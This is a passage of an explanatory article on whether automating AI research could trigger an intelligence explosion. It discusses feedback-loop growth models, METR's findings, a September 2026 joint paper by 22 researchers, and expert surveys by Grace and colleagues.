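Anthropic's staff and stock of chips were growing the whole time, so a doubled pace does not show that progress could sustain its own acceleration. In the simplest growth model, if those outside inputs grow at a steady rate and the loop strength s stays below one, feedback eventually multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 1/(1 − s). A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace, 0.8 multiplies it by five and 0.9 by ten. If s is one or more, the pace keeps increasing.

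METR's result is therefore what we would expect from a loop of moderate strength, and it is surprisingly close to the rough figure of 0.6 from Cunningham and colleagues. The agreement may be partly luck, because METR measured capability, which also depends on training compute, so algorithms alone may have sped up by more than a factor of two. Based on the table of hypothetical years, for capability to improve 1.9 times as fast with no change in the growth of compute, algorithms would have to improve about three times as fast as before, which corresponds to a strength of two-thirds.

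Lambert's idea of lossy self-improvement fits this picture if the strength stays the same, because the pace would then level off at some multiple of the old pace. Anthropic's review queues and the close supervision that OpenAI's agents need are examples of the friction he expects.

Jack Clark estimated in May 2026 that there was a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further". By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried enough to publish an essay urging companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

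A single doubling fits both views, but the next year should help show which is right. Lambert will look right if the pace settles at two or two and a half times the old one, and Clark will if it reaches four or five times without a matching rise in spending. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in its final one. On present evidence, the loop is stronger than sceptics expected a year ago, but nobody has shown that it is strong enough to produce what Clark forecasts.

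### A joint paper from rivals and critics

In September 2026, 22 researchers published a joint assessment of the possibility. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have warned for years about advanced AI, and Clark and Jakub Pachocki, who help run two of the companies building it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. It focuses on software because software has the fastest feedback loop.

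Their argument depends on how many researchers AI could supply. Once AI systems match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's models, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on its chips. Leading companies now employ thousands. If efficiency kept improving at the present rate, the automated workforce would then grow another hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

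The paper estimates the effect on progress using Ho and Whitfill's central values for the return to research, which run from 1.2 to 1.9. If the return stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Progress would slow down if the return were below one, and some of the published ranges include such values. According to the paper, the uncertainty is substantial and the data are limited.

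Chan and colleagues are more cautious about other obstacles. They find mixed evidence on computing power for experiments and have no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs, which can take three months or more. They expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028, unless AI can learn from data that it generates and checks itself, as it already does in programming and mathematics.

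The paper concludes that gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. It bases this judgement on existing studies, not new measurements of the loop. The paper also describes Anthropic's 26 per cent as work that AI "autonomously completed" under high-level supervision, which is a stronger claim than the company's definition that AI can do most of a task.

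Its most useful proposal would require companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, how quickly algorithms improve, and how much of the research AI does. With those figures, outsiders could estimate the strength of the feedback loop without spending eleven weeks inside a company, and compare one company with another.

### What researchers expect

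The 22 chose to sign a paper about an intelligence explosion, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the field as a whole believes. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a broader group in 2016 and published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied.

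One question asked how likely an argument much like Good's was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Twelve per cent of those who answered chose "quite likely", 17 per cent "likely", 21 per cent "about even", 24 per cent "unlikely" and 26 per cent "quite unlikely". In a much larger survey that Grace and others ran in 2023, with 2,778 respondents, about half also thought the chance was even or better.

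The same researchers answered differently when the 2016 survey asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. Depending on which figure is quoted, experts can appear to dismiss an explosion or to expect one.

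These surveys show that the idea is neither a fringe belief nor a consensus among people who work on AI, but they cannot show how strong the loop is. The respondents in 2016 had never worked with an AI that could do research, so most had no more data on the question than Good had. Four-fifths of the people Grace contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the future of AI. Experience of AI research also does not guarantee good judgement about its speed. In METR's trial, developers thought that AI had sped up their work when it had slowed it down.

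Forecasters who follow the subject closely have done little better so far. Before METR's report, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Many people moved their forecasts earlier after METR's report, so those forecasts are not independent evidence for its findings.
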